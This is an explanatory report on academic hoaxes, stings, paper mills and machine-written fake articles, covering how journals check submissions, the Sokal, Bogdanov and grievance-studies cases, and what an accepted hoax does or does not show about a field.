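# Academic hoaxes and machine-generated fake articles: how they imitate journals, how they are detected and what publishers do

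## Hoaxes, stings and frauds, and how a journal decides

An academic hoax is a fake article that someone submits to a scholarly journal, planning to reveal the trick afterwards. Hoaxers have wanted to mock a field, embarrass an editor, or find out whether anyone at a journal reads the submissions. Other people write fake articles to get a degree, a promotion or a fee, and have no plan to reveal anything. Both kinds of fake have to look like the papers in one particular journal, called the target journal. Writing one used to take some knowledge of the field, but a chatbot can now produce a passable imitation in minutes.

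Knowing whether a person or a program wrote a paper doesn't establish whether the study it reports took place. The two questions have become easy to confuse now that machine text is so easy to produce. A chemist may spend a year on an experiment and then have a program draft every sentence of the paper, which may still be entirely accurate. Another chemist may invent an experiment and write up the fabricated results by hand.

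A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its billions of numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Further training makes the model follow a user's instructions. It can produce "we recruited 48 patients" because similar sentences appear at that point in medical papers, even if there were no patients. It can also write up a real study if given the measurements.

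### What a journal checks and what it takes on trust

An author submits a manuscript to a journal through an upload form, along with figures, the names and employers of the co-authors, and usually some declarations, such as that the work is new or that an ethics board approved any research on people. Staff can check some of this. *Putting Research Integrity Checks Where They Belong* (2024), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, lists plagiarism scans, analysis of figures, identity checks on authors and reviewers, and opening the data links to see whether the authors deposited anything. It expects journals to add further checks because of paper mills, the businesses that sell manuscripts or places on author lists. These include whether the named authors are real people, whether they work at the institutions on the title page, and whether those institutions exist. All of these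 checks concern the document or the people, and none involves observing the research.

Next, an editor decides whether to send the paper to referees or reject it outright. Editors who receive many submissions can't read each one closely. Langari (2024), editor in chief of the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* for 21 years, reported more than 10,000 submissions in one year and a rejection rate of 82.5%. Some of the rejected papers had clearly come from paper mills or AI tools. About 1,750 papers a year would still get through at that rate, and an editor who catches the clumsy fakes learns little about the careful ones.

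The remaining manuscripts go to referees, usually two or three researchers in the field, who advise on whether to publish. Referees mostly work unpaid, and so do many editors, as Tranter, Creagh and Crawley stress in an editorial on the flood of machine-made text. Referees ask whether the question matters, whether the method suits it and whether the conclusions follow from the results, but they take the results themselves as given. Melinda Baldwin said in *Fraud and Peer Review*, a 2022 interview for The Scholarly Kitchen, that peer review "is not set up to detect fraud". A careful referee may notice that the methods and the data don't fit together, but most begin by assuming good faith. In *Peer review beyond trust*, Eggleton, who works at the physics publisher IOP Publishing, describes another layer of trust, in the reviewers' own identity, independence and expertise, and warns of "reviewer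 mills" that abuse it.

The biggest thing a journal takes on trust is that the study happened. Nobody rings the hospital to ask about the 48 patients. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that journals should treat open data as a frontline defence against fraud. Open data would give a suspicious reader something to examine, though a determined forger can invent a dataset too.

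If the referees see promise, the author revises. In 2001 IOP's journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity* considered a paper about the physics of the Big Bang by Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who presented science programmes on television. The twins later posted the letters in Kuperberg's newsgroup thread *If not a hoax, it's still an embarassment* (2002). The first referee's report, sent on 15 February, dealt entirely with misprints and formatting: a stray letter "h", "filed" for "field", commas missing from the references. The second referee rated the paper "Sound, original and of interest" and asked for seven clarifications, including what kind of field theory the twins had in mind and how the universe got from the first phase they proposed to the one people see today. The twins sent a longer version in June. The referee found it much better and suggested adding a simple worked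 example, and the journal accepted the paper on 24 August. The referee had asked some good questions, but this sort of revision favours an author who can supply more text on request, whether or not the text makes sense.

A paper that a harsher referee stops at one journal can still be published in another. *The Bogdanov Affair* (Baez, 2004) reproduces a report that Eli Hawkins wrote for *Journal of Physics A* on another of the twins' manuscripts. The manuscript's main result was that the early universe, being in thermal equilibrium, should be in a KMS state. Hawkins pointed out that, for a quantum system, the KMS condition is the definition of thermal equilibrium. The hard part would have been to specify the quantum system, which the manuscript never did. Hawkins recommended that no journal publish it. A paper of the same title appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Physics* in 2002.

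Subscription journals charge readers, while many open-access journals, which anyone may read free, charge the author a fee to publish an accepted paper. The fee is legitimate in itself, but the journal earns it only if it accepts the paper. Predatory journals exploit this. *Stinging predatory journals* (Larson and Shelomi, 2025) describes them as using the open-access model for profit, often with minimal or no peer review. Some outward signs of quality are also easy to fake, including the impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) put the number of journals advertising dubious impact factors at 20,000.

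Pascual Diago, who teaches mathematics education at the University of Valencia, submitted a fake paper to such a journal and described the process in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. Tired of spam invitations, Diago had ChatGPT write a paper for the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* about teaching mathematics through obstetric metaphors, which supposedly cut birth anxiety by 13.7%. The references cited authors named Sneakydez and Cheatillo. Diago submitted the paper on 3 November 2025, and nine days later the journal accepted it with minor modifications. Diago highlighted random passages in yellow, added the citations the reviewers had demanded and a few invented ones, and sent the file back otherwise unchanged. The journal gave final acceptance within the hour and then sent an invoice for $2,949. Diago never paid, but the journal published the paper anyway.

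Retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on an article, usually starts with a complaint from outside. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends that editors investigate concerns about data. Mol, Thornton and Li, in *Experience With Communications to Medical Journals Requesting Investigation Into Published Articles*, set out to follow such complaints because nobody knew how well the process worked. Their grounds for suspicion included impossible timelines, implausibly large effects and tables copied from other articles, all of which a reader can spot in the published article. Retraction Watch's database contained more than 64,000 retractions in April, according to its *Weekend reads* (2026). Editors may regret publishing an article and still not retract it. The editorial board of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* agreed in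 September 2002 that it should not have published the Bogdanov paper, but said it had no plans to withdraw it and pointed critics to the journal's section for comments and replies.

### Intent and gain

Whether people call a fake paper a hoax, a sting or a fraud depends largely on the author's motive, but a journal has only the manuscript to judge by. Most cases can be classified by asking whether the author meant to deceive, whether they meant to reveal the deception, and who gains from it.

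| | Intent to deceive? | Intent to reveal? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax | Yes | Yes | The hoaxer, in attention or in an argument won |
| Sting | Yes | Yes, as the result of a test | The tester, and readers who learn how journals behave |
| Fabricated paper outside a hoax | Nearly always | No | The author, in degrees, jobs or grants |
| Paper-mill product | Yes | No | The mill, in money; the buyer, in a publication |
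| False attribution | Yes | Rarely | Whoever borrows the name |

A sting is a hoax designed to test how journals behave, usually with several submissions. Larson and Shelomi want each one to contain faults that would stop it at a reputable journal, and to end in a public statement. Both demands make sense, because accepting a paper without such faults is little evidence about a journal, and a fake that is never disclosed stays in the literature. Hoaxers and stingers still lie to editors, and some people think confessing later doesn't excuse it. Predatory Publishing quotes Teixeira da Silva's view that any false element, even a made-up email address, makes a paper unethical "without exception".

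A fabricated paper reports a study, data or sources that don't exist, whoever or whatever wrote it. Most stings are fabricated papers too, and differ from the rest only in the plan to reveal the fabrication. A paper can also be fabricated without any intent to deceive, as when an author lets a chatbot supply the bibliography and doesn't notice that two of the works don't exist.

The list of authors on a paper-mill article is always false, and the study underneath may or may not be real. In an interview with Berroir (2026), *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*, Yagmur Ozturk said that mills mainly sell authorship of articles, often very bad ones, that the buyer did not write. Mills also sell citations and help with visas. Ozturk and three colleagues searched for mill papers in the conference proceedings of the engineering society IEEE. They expected to find about a hundred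 offers and counted nearly 4,000. In August 2026 an agency called Springer Journals Online sent the computer scientist Richard Fateman an unsolicited offer of paid co-authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026). The agency's website went down four days after that report, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Springer’ agency website offering authorship for sale goes down* (2026).

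False attribution puts a real person's name on an article without that person's knowledge. Unlike a paper mill's customer, who pays to be named as an author on someone else's work, the person named gains nothing and may have to spend months getting the article taken down.

### Cases that resist the definitions

The Bogdanov papers first became famous as a supposed hoax. In October 2002 a rumour spread that the twins had published at least five meaningless physics papers, and earned doctorates with them, as a prank like the one the physicist Alan Sokal had played on a cultural-studies journal. The twins denied it at once, as The Register reported in *Bogdanov brothers deny bogosity* (2002). The physicist who had started the rumour apologised.

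Baez (2010), who works on topological quantum field theory, wrote in *The Bogdanoff Affair* that the Bogdanoffs' papers had the right buzzwords "in approximately the right order" but no logic. One paper claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is aligned with the Big Bang, but the Big Bang happened everywhere, so a plane cannot line up with it. Roman Jackiw of MIT, who had approved Igor's thesis, defended it at the time as showing some originality and some familiarity with the jargon. France's national research agency concluded in a report, public since 2010, that the theses had no scientific value.

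Baez ruled out a Sokal-type hoax because the twins had lost too much face for that to be a plausible plan, which left either some other trick or sincere belief. Igor had failed his first thesis defence, and his advisers then agreed to grant the doctorate if he published three peer-reviewed articles. That gave him a reason to get into print but little reason to confess to a hoax. Nobody outside can say whether there was any intent to deceive. Emails defending the work later arrived from a "Professor Yang" of a Hong Kong institute that did not exist, and the physicist Jacques Distler traced one to France. The emails look bad, but they are evidence of how somebody defended the papers, not of what the twins believed when they wrote them. The papers do not count as fabricated either, since they are theoretical and report no experiments. Most likely, they were just bad papers that several referees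 passed.

The *Journal of AI Slop* is a parody and not a hoax, because its papers can be machine-written and fabricated without deceiving anyone. It went online on 28 November 2025, according to Product Hunt's *The Journal of AI Slop* (2025), and takes only papers with at least one language model as an author. Its founder, Jamie Taylor, explained in the Product Hunt launch post that five models review each submission and that three votes are enough to publish. If a model's review is too garbled for the software to read, Taylor counts that as a success. The motto on the journal's home page is "All Sarcasm, No Rigour." However, readers may need that setting to recognise the parody. Taylor tells authors that if the models publish a paper, "you can cite it", and a reader who finds the citation somewhere else will not see the motto.

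Hoaxes that nobody reveals are harder still. Rosson (2005), in *Brian McHale on Literary Hoaxes*, reports that the literary scholar Brian McHale reserves the phrase "genuine hoax" for a deception whose maker never means to be found out, which this report calls a fraud. But an author who planned to confess and never did leaves behind exactly the same article. According to an account at George Mason University, the scholar Mark Sample came across a published fake essay on the novelist David Foster Wallace, then found that at least one graduate student had cited it as serious research. The author's intentions made no difference to that student, though they matter for counting hoaxes. According to Southerly's *Why is a literary hoax?*, people know of a hoax only once someone has unmasked it. Every list of hoaxes therefore leaves out those that were never exposed.

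Editors, too, may not know why a fake paper was submitted. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, received a batch of senseless papers with strong signs of machine generation and, often, false university affiliations. He suspected that someone was testing the journal's detection systems, according to an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*. He may be right, or the senders may have wanted publications. Rejecting the papers was correct in either case, so an editor didn't need to know the motive.

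An honest study drafted entirely by a model should be an easy case if the author discloses it, because there is no deception and the only dispute left is about credit. Commenters on Woit's post *Theoretical Physics Slop* argued over whether the physicist Steve Hsu should have listed a language model as co-author of a paper. Woit expected others to use models in the same way without disclosing it. Failing to disclose it misleads readers about who wrote the paper and may break a journal's rules, but it does not make the physics false.

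Real papers can also be honest in one part and fabricated in another. Scientific American reported that the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, produced a formally passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. The faults in its output included duplicated figures and references to works that do not exist. Because a program can run an experiment and still cite invented works, a checker has to test the data and the references separately.

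## Hoaxes written by hand for a chosen journal

The best-known hoax written by hand is by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. According to *Sokal's Hoax* (1996), he sent a sham article titled "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" to *Social Text* in late 1994. *Social Text* is an American journal of cultural studies, a field that looks at culture as a product of politics and power. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and quantum gravity is the still speculative physics that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity.

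*Social Text* published Alan Sokal's hoax article in spring 1996, and Sokal revealed the hoax almost at once in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, published in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. He explained that the article opens by mocking as "dogma" the belief that a world exists independently of human beings. It then declares, without giving a reason, that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. After that, it cites philosophical remarks by the physicists Heisenberg and Bohr and links French theorists to scientific ideas, such as Derrida to general relativity and Lacan to topology. From these it concludes that science has abolished objective reality and should therefore serve progressive politics. Sokal deliberately wrote the argument so that no step follows from the one before.

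The physics and mathematics are wrong in ways that a student could catch. In one passage Sokal claims that the number π and Newton's gravitational constant G are not constant and have an "ineluctable historicity". But π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter in Euclid's geometry, and history can't change it. In another passage he links being "pro-choice" on abortion to the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained the pun in a letter to Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the affair. However, every work Sokal cited exists and every quotation is accurate, so an editor who checked the footnotes would have found nothing wrong.

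*Social Text* had no outside referees. Its co-editor Andrew Ross explained the editors' handling of Sokal's article in a draft reply of 7 May 1996, which Windward (1996), in *Re: Sokal article*, forwarded to a mailing list. Ross described the journal as closer to the small political magazines of the independent left than to a scientific journal. He wrote that the editors found the article "a little hokey" and would have rejected it from a humanities scholar, but took it for a scientist's sincere if clumsy attempt at philosophy. They asked Sokal to cut much of the speculation and most of the footnotes. He resisted, and the article's fate remained undecided for some months. The editors then planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel between scientists and the scholars who study science as a social activity, and included the article unrevised.

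Sokal remembered this differently, saying he had repeatedly asked for "substantive comments, suggestions and criticisms" and never received any, according to electronic book review's *sokal text*. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* he added that some of the editors' chronology didn't match the letters and emails he had kept. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a request to shorten an article isn't a comment on whether its physics is right. Neither account includes anyone who knew physics reading the article before it went to print. In their full reply, published in *Lingua Franca* that summer, Ross and his fellow editor Bruce Robbins wrote that professional standards "are not finally relevant to us", a line the literary scholar Franco Moretti quoted against them in a letter.

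The sociologist Steve Fuller, who had an article in the same issue, admitted in *Lingua Franca* that he had also missed the hoax. He had put the oddities down to a physicist who didn't know the history of his own subject. Using his real name and job therefore helped Sokal persuade readers, who forgave in a physicist what they would not have accepted from a colleague. According to Ross, one of the editors suspected even after the reveal that Sokal had meant every word and then lost his nerve. Robbins later described hearing the words "Social Text" on the radio, followed by laughter. Sokal offered the journal an afterword explaining why he had written the parody. *Social Text* rejected it for failing to meet its intellectual standards, according to Sokal's *Papers by Alan Sokal on the "Social Text Affair"*.

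### Twenty papers for the journals of identity

Two decades later, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian tried the same thing on a much larger scale. (Peter Boghossian, who taught philosophy at Portland State University, is not the Paul Boghossian who wrote to *Lingua Franca*.) They targeted gender studies, fat studies, critical race theory and neighbouring fields, which they grouped as "grievance studies". Lindsay and Boghossian had already published one hoax in May 2017, a paper claiming that penises conceptually cause climate change, but it appeared in a poor journal that charged authors a fee, so it was weak evidence about gender studies. Their own account of the new project, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), lists three rules they set themselves: they would aim almost exclusively at ranked journals, pay no fees, and own up if any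 editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax.

Their first attempts failed, and by November 2017 they had decided they were wrong to expect good journals in these fields to print obvious nonsense. They began studying the literature instead of parodying it. For each paper, they picked a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, then searched published papers for support. They invented no references, and they applied what they learned from each reviewer's report to the next paper. After a few months, editors were sending nearly all of their manuscripts to full peer review.

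When they went public on 2 October 2018, the twenty manuscripts stood as follows.

| Status at the reveal | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Accepted and published | 4 |
| Accepted, not yet published | 3 |
| Revised and resubmitted, awaiting a decision | 2 |
| Under first review at a journal | 1 |
| Rejected or sent back, with no time left to resubmit | 4 |
| Abandoned as beyond repair | 6 |

The hoaxers guessed that ten to twelve of their papers would eventually have been accepted, but nobody can check that. Lagerspetz (2020) found in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* that journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the papers, and that papers claiming to rest on empirical data did better than those that didn't.

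Three of the four published papers reported invented data. One described unwanted mounting among dogs in Portland's parks, and another described the talk of male customers at Hooters, a restaurant chain known for scantily dressed waitresses. The third, in *Sexuality & Culture*, argued that straight men would become less transphobic if they used sex toys on themselves. The fourth, which had no data, argued in *Fat Studies* for a non-competitive kind of bodybuilding that displays fat bodies. One of the unpublished papers claimed that four men had watched 2,328 hours of pornography and taken a test of unconscious bias before and after each session. A reviewer for *Porn Studies* recommended removing the numbers because statistics on four people mean very little.

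### The dog-park paper and the *Mein Kampf* paper

"Helen Wilson", an invented author, sent the dog-park paper to *Gender, Place & Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. Wilson claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours at three dog parks in Portland, sitting on benches, counting 1,004 "dog rape/humping incidents" and noting how the owners reacted. Owners supposedly tried to intervene 97% of the time when a male dog mounted another male, but only 32% of the time when he mounted a female. The paper concluded that dog parks are "rape-condoning spaces" where human attitudes to sexual violence are on display. Wilson also reported examining the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs, or about one every six minutes of the fieldwork.

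The journal rejected the first version of *Dog Park*, though the managing editor hoped to see a different one. Three reviewers then read the next version. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose (2018) published the reviewers' reports beside the final text, and readers can easily trace individual requests from the reports to that text.

| What the reviewer asked for | What the published paper contains |
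|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: acknowledge that people got anonymity while dogs had their genitals inspected | An assurance that the author handled dogs "in the most minimally intrusive way possible" |
| Reviewer 2: explain the method, which might be "multispecies ethnography" | The label "multispecies urban ethnography", with a list of steps close to the reviewer's own guess |
| Reviewer 2: admit that the study ignored breed, and consider two writers on race and dog breeds | A paragraph on breed that cites both writers |
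| Reviewer 3: ask how "human discourses of rape culture get mapped onto dogs' sexual encounters" | The same words, as the first research question |
| Reviewer 3: drop the question about fur colour | No question about fur colour |

Some of the reviewers' questions came close to exposing the invented data. Reviewer 3 was startled by a rate of one rape an hour and asked what training the author had in animal behaviour. In reply, Wilson conceded the limits of "my own situatedness as a human, rather than as a dog". Reviewer 2 asked for excerpts from the field notes, which the hoaxers would have had to invent, but added that their absence was "not deal-breaking" and that a reminder of the percentages might do instead. The published discussion section repeats the percentages and quotes no field notes. According to the hoaxers, neither the reviewers nor the editors asked to see the data.

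The managing editor had allowed three months for the revision. The hoaxers finished it in less than four weeks, and the journal accepted the paper on 19 February 2018. In May an editor chose it as one of twelve lead articles to mark the journal's 25th anniversary, remarking that it touched on many themes from past work in feminist geography. The remark was accurate, because the hoaxers had built the paper from that work.

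The other paper that drew most attention contained no data. The hoaxers started from a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* on what the Nazi movement should demand of its members, and wrote an essay on what feminism should demand of feminists. It argued that a feminism of individual choice should give way to one of solidarity with the most oppressed women. They submitted it to *Feminist Theory* under two invented names. One reviewer was "very sympathetic to the core arguments". Another was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument and its politics, but could not recommend publishing it as it stood. They then tried *Affilia*, a feminist journal of social work. Its reviewers asked for changes, and after the second round a co-editor reported that the reviewers were very favourable and that only "a few minor outstanding issues" remained. *Affilia* accepted the essay shortly before the reveal and so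 never published it.

The *Affilia* essay kept so little of Hitler's wording that a reviewer who knew *Mein Kampf* well could have failed to recognise it. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Cole, a psychologist at the University of Essex, compared the hoax papers with what the hoaxers had told the press. Cole reported that one plagiarism checker found 0.2% similarity between the essay and other texts, and that another found none. Lindsay had said in a podcast interview that he replaced Hitler's references to the Nazi party with "intersectional feminism". That phrase appears four times in the essay, but never in place of Hitler's words. Some traces survive, such as a warning against "half-measures", but Hitler's warning continues with a call for ruthless fanaticism and the essay's with a plea not to be selfish.

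Cole found that other papers the editors accepted were also milder than the hoaxers later described. The hoaxers often said that the dog-park paper recommended training men like dogs, with shock collars, but the published text calls the training "purely metaphorical". The reviewers' reports support Cole here. Reviewer 1 mentioned electric shocks only to ask whether the author was endorsing them for dogs, "and not men". In the Hooters paper, the invented customers talked about the waitresses in such violent terms that its conclusion about sexism was hardly absurd. Cole credits Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), three doctoral students at the London School of Economics, with first noticing the exaggeration. Cole attributes it to faulty memory and a rush to publish, which is generous but possible.

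Readers caught the dog-park paper before the hoaxers were ready to reveal it. A writer at the magazine *Reason* had at first suspected a hoax but decided the paper was real, and later had to correct the article. The correction now appears in its headline, *This Study, 'Rape Culture and Queer Performativity at Urban Dog Parks'*. In late July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks weak scholarship posted about the paper, and journalists looked for Helen Wilson and her institute but found no trace of either. The journal asked Wilson to prove her identity and published a warning about the paper. Early in August the hoaxers confessed to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published its story two months later.

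The journal and Boghossian's university then objected to different things. The retraction notice in *Gender, Place & Culture* cites a clause of the publishing agreement under which authors promise not to invent an identity, and does not mention the data. A committee at Portland State focused mainly on the data. It unanimously called the article an "unambiguous example of research data fabrication", according to Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), a protest by Boghossian's two co-authors. The university's ethics board also ruled that the project had used editors and reviewers as human subjects without approval. The university barred Boghossian from research on people, at least until he had taken a training course.

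### Smaller hoaxes aimed at one journal or school

The French sociologists Manuel Quinon and Arnaud Saint-Martin wrote a single hoax article for *Sociétés*, a journal founded by Michel Maffesoli, a sociologist who holds that modern society has given way to a postmodern one of tribes and shared emotion. Posing as a Canadian named Jean-Pierre Tremblay, they interpreted Autolib', the small electric cars that Parisians could then hire by the hour, as a sign of that change. They confessed in March 2015, soon after the article came out, and the journal withdrew it.

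Two philosophers of science, Anouk Barberousse and Philippe Huneman, invented "Benedetta Tripodi" to target the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who builds a theory of being on set theory. Tripodi's article, on ontology and "(non-)being-queer", appeared in *Badiou Studies* in an issue devoted to feminism. Barberousse and Huneman revealed the hoax in April 2016, and the journal retracted the article. Like Sokal, they had put political claims in mathematical language, but they wrote for a journal whose readers already thought mathematics was relevant to politics.

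A German hoax targeted different convictions. *Taking nonsense seriously* (Hannah, 2024) mentions it beside the dog-park paper because both were about dogs. The hoax's invented author, Christiane Schulte, traced the ancestry of the Alsatians that guarded the East German border back to those of the Nazi concentration camps. The journal, *Totalitarismus und Demokratie*, specialises in comparing dictatorships, so its editors might have hoped to find this kind of continuity between Nazi and communist rule.

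In 2021 *Higher Education Quarterly* published a survey in which American academics reported pressure from right-wing donors over hiring and research. The survey was invented, and the initials of its two supposed authors spelled SOKAL III. Mind Matters' *Are Sokal Hoaxes Really Helping Reform Science?* (2021) presented it as a repeat of earlier hoaxes. The journal retracted the article. Many people who study universities already worry, with some reason, about donors' influence, so survey results that confirm the worry don't look like a joke. Sokal's hoax was very different, because anyone with the right training could have seen through it from the text alone.

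In 2020, a group angry about bad medicine wrote a hoax paper about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some French doctors were promoting against Covid-19 on weak evidence. The group, which included the general practitioner Michaël Rochoy and the philosopher Florian Cova, chose the *Asian Journal of Medicine and Health*, which charges authors a fee and had just published a study in the drug's favour. They sent it a paper on whether the drug could also prevent push-scooter accidents, and listed Nemo Macron, the French president's dog, as an author. The journal published the paper in August and retracted it soon after the joke had spread. The group had imitated the small samples and sweeping conclusions of the studies they were mocking. It's hard to say how much this imitation mattered, because the journal missed the dog's name and may have accepted the paper without caring about its conclusions,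 or without reading it.

### What the imitations have in common

The hoaxers used similar methods at the journals where someone did read the papers. They wrote in the journal's vocabulary, and reviewers sometimes corrected their mistakes. A reviewer for *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because "frontier" suggests colonial conquest, and told the author to find another term. A reviewer of the sex-toy paper proposed the word "transhysteria", which the hoaxers adopted as one of the paper's new concepts.

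The hoaxes also cited the target's own literature heavily, and Sokal and the grievance-studies papers cited it accurately. In *A beginner's manual to grievance gibberish*, published in Standpoint, the three grievance-studies hoaxers recommend using the references of a few big papers to find more, and adding at least one paper that criticises the main sources, to look as if the author has followed the debate. They recorded which journals had printed which claims to decide where to send their own. One easy method was to apply a published argument to a related subject. A real paper had called for a feminist approach to glaciers, so they wrote one calling for a feminist astronomy that would include astrology, and two reviewers for *Women's Studies International Forum* found the idea promising.

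The hoaxes usually reached conclusions that the editors would welcome. Sokal thought *Social Text* had accepted his article for this reason, while Ross said the editors thought a physicist's venture into philosophy worth encouraging. Both explanations could be true. But agreement alone wasn't enough to get a paper accepted. The *Feminist Theory* reviewer who was "extremely sympathetic" still voted against the *Mein Kampf* essay, and *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, sent back a paper on classroom privilege three times even though its reviewers praised the project.

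Sokal refused to change his text, but the editors published it anyway because they wanted a physicist in their special issue. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian instead gave reviewers whatever they asked for, a policy they called "reviewer appeasement". The policy worked, but Lagerspetz argues that by following good advice closely they learned to write acceptable articles, and the line between a hoax and a serious paper began to blur. The Hooters paper may have become a serious paper, except that its notes from Hooters were invented.

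The final drafts of the twenty papers came to almost 180,000 words. Cole calculated from an interview with Pluckrose that the three hoaxers together spent about 155 hours a week on the project, the equivalent of nearly four full-time jobs.

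## What an accepted hoax proves

Hoaxers who get a paper accepted often argue from the acceptance to a verdict on a whole field. The argument goes like this:

1. The paper was worthless.
2. Competent reviewers would have seen that.
3. The journal accepted it.
4. The journal represents its field.
5. So the field's standards are bad.

About a year after his own hoax, Sokal conceded that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact of publication (quoted by the sociologist al-Gharbi, 2018, in *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax*). He thought it proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had printed an article on quantum physics they couldn't understand, without asking anyone who could.

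Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian wanted to prove more. They called on all major universities to review gender studies, critical race theory and other fields based on "theory", including parts of sociology and anthropology. However, they wrote in Areo that their project "absolutely" did not show academia to be corrupt, and they asked readers not to claim that it did.

### Whether the paper was worthless

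Sokal's physics was plainly worthless, since anyone can check whether π changes with history. It's harder to say this of the grievance-studies papers. The blog post *On latest academic hoax* (2018) objects that the hoaxers took arguments they personally found outlandish and guessed correctly that certain editors would like them. On this view they only passed an "ideological Turing test", which measures how well someone can mimic the other side's beliefs. An atheist who writes a convincing sermon hasn't shown that sermons are nonsense. Cole (2021) argues that the whole case depends on whether the papers were absurd, and that the hoaxers never tested this. They could have mixed their conclusions with some from genuine papers and asked readers to pick out the absurd ones.

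The hoaxers answered in Areo that working backwards from a chosen conclusion made the papers worthless. They called the method sophistry and "a forgery of knowledge". This is a good answer for the papers with invented data, because made-up dog counts are worthless as evidence in any field. It is weaker for the theoretical papers, since an argument can be sound even if its author doesn't believe it. The hoaxers later blurred their position in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021), where they defended their methods but agreed with Cole that the project should not be understood as hoaxes and that *Fat Studies* should reinstate the bodybuilding paper.

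The hoaxers may have meant that their paper was no worse than others in the journal. Al-Gharbi rejects the argument that if only the author's intentions separate the fakes from the sincere papers, the sincere papers are no better. He points out that the journals had turned away the hoaxers' early nonsense, so they were telling some papers from others. He also quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who was reminded of a story about pupils who programmed a computer to do their homework. The principal didn't punish them, because they had to master the subject to write the program.

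"Moon Meetings", a rambling monologue on feminist spirituality, is probably the accepted paper that best fits the word "worthless". Lindsay wrote it in under six hours, taking much of the verse from a program that generates teenage angst poetry. The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted it without asking for changes. But Lagerspetz (2020), in a Finnish summary of his analysis of the project, points out that it was a literary text and that the journal accepted it without peer review. Its acceptance is therefore not evidence of what reviewers notice.

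### Whether competent reviewers would have noticed

According to Lagerspetz, reviewers have hardly any way to recognise invented results. They can ask for more detail about the methods when results look surprising, as the dog-park reviewers did, but a forger can invent that too. The hoaxers replied that some of their numbers were plainly unbelievable, and that the reviewers' comments were more revealing than the acceptances. They wrote in Areo that reviewers had frequently pushed them to be more politically biased. Journals also invited them four times to review other people's papers, which they declined on ethical grounds.

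To judge those reviewers, we need to know how much competent reviewers catch elsewhere. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested this at the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. They randomly assigned 607 of its reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Over the course of the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in it. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a review article on predatory publishing.

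The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

One of the reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment, Greenhalgh, objected that the researchers had treated reviewing as error-spotting. Greenhalgh had seen that the paper was hopeless, sent in "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to work, and nobody asked for a fuller list. Such brief rejections must explain some of the low scores, but they can't explain the scores of reviewers who didn't reject the papers, who found even fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw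 in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

Even competent reviewers might not catch a faulty method, though those who know the subject would probably catch a much cruder error, such as a claim that π has changed. Accepting a blatant fake is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, but good journals tend to reject such papers, as the grievance-studies hoaxers found in their first months. Journals are more likely to accept a subtle fake, but competent reviewers might have missed it too.

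### What an acceptance amounts to

The grievance-studies project produced seven acceptances, but people have divided that number by several different totals.

| Out of | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All papers written | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Papers either accepted or abandoned | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| Final decisions in the hoaxers' published files | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Submissions in the published files | 7 of 28 | 25% |
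| Submissions by Lindsay's later count | 7 of 48 | 15% |

Lagerspetz worked out the totals of 21 and 28 from the correspondence on the hoaxers' website, where he found 19 manuscripts, not 20. The total of 48 comes from a tweet by Lindsay and seems to include early attempts that the website leaves out.

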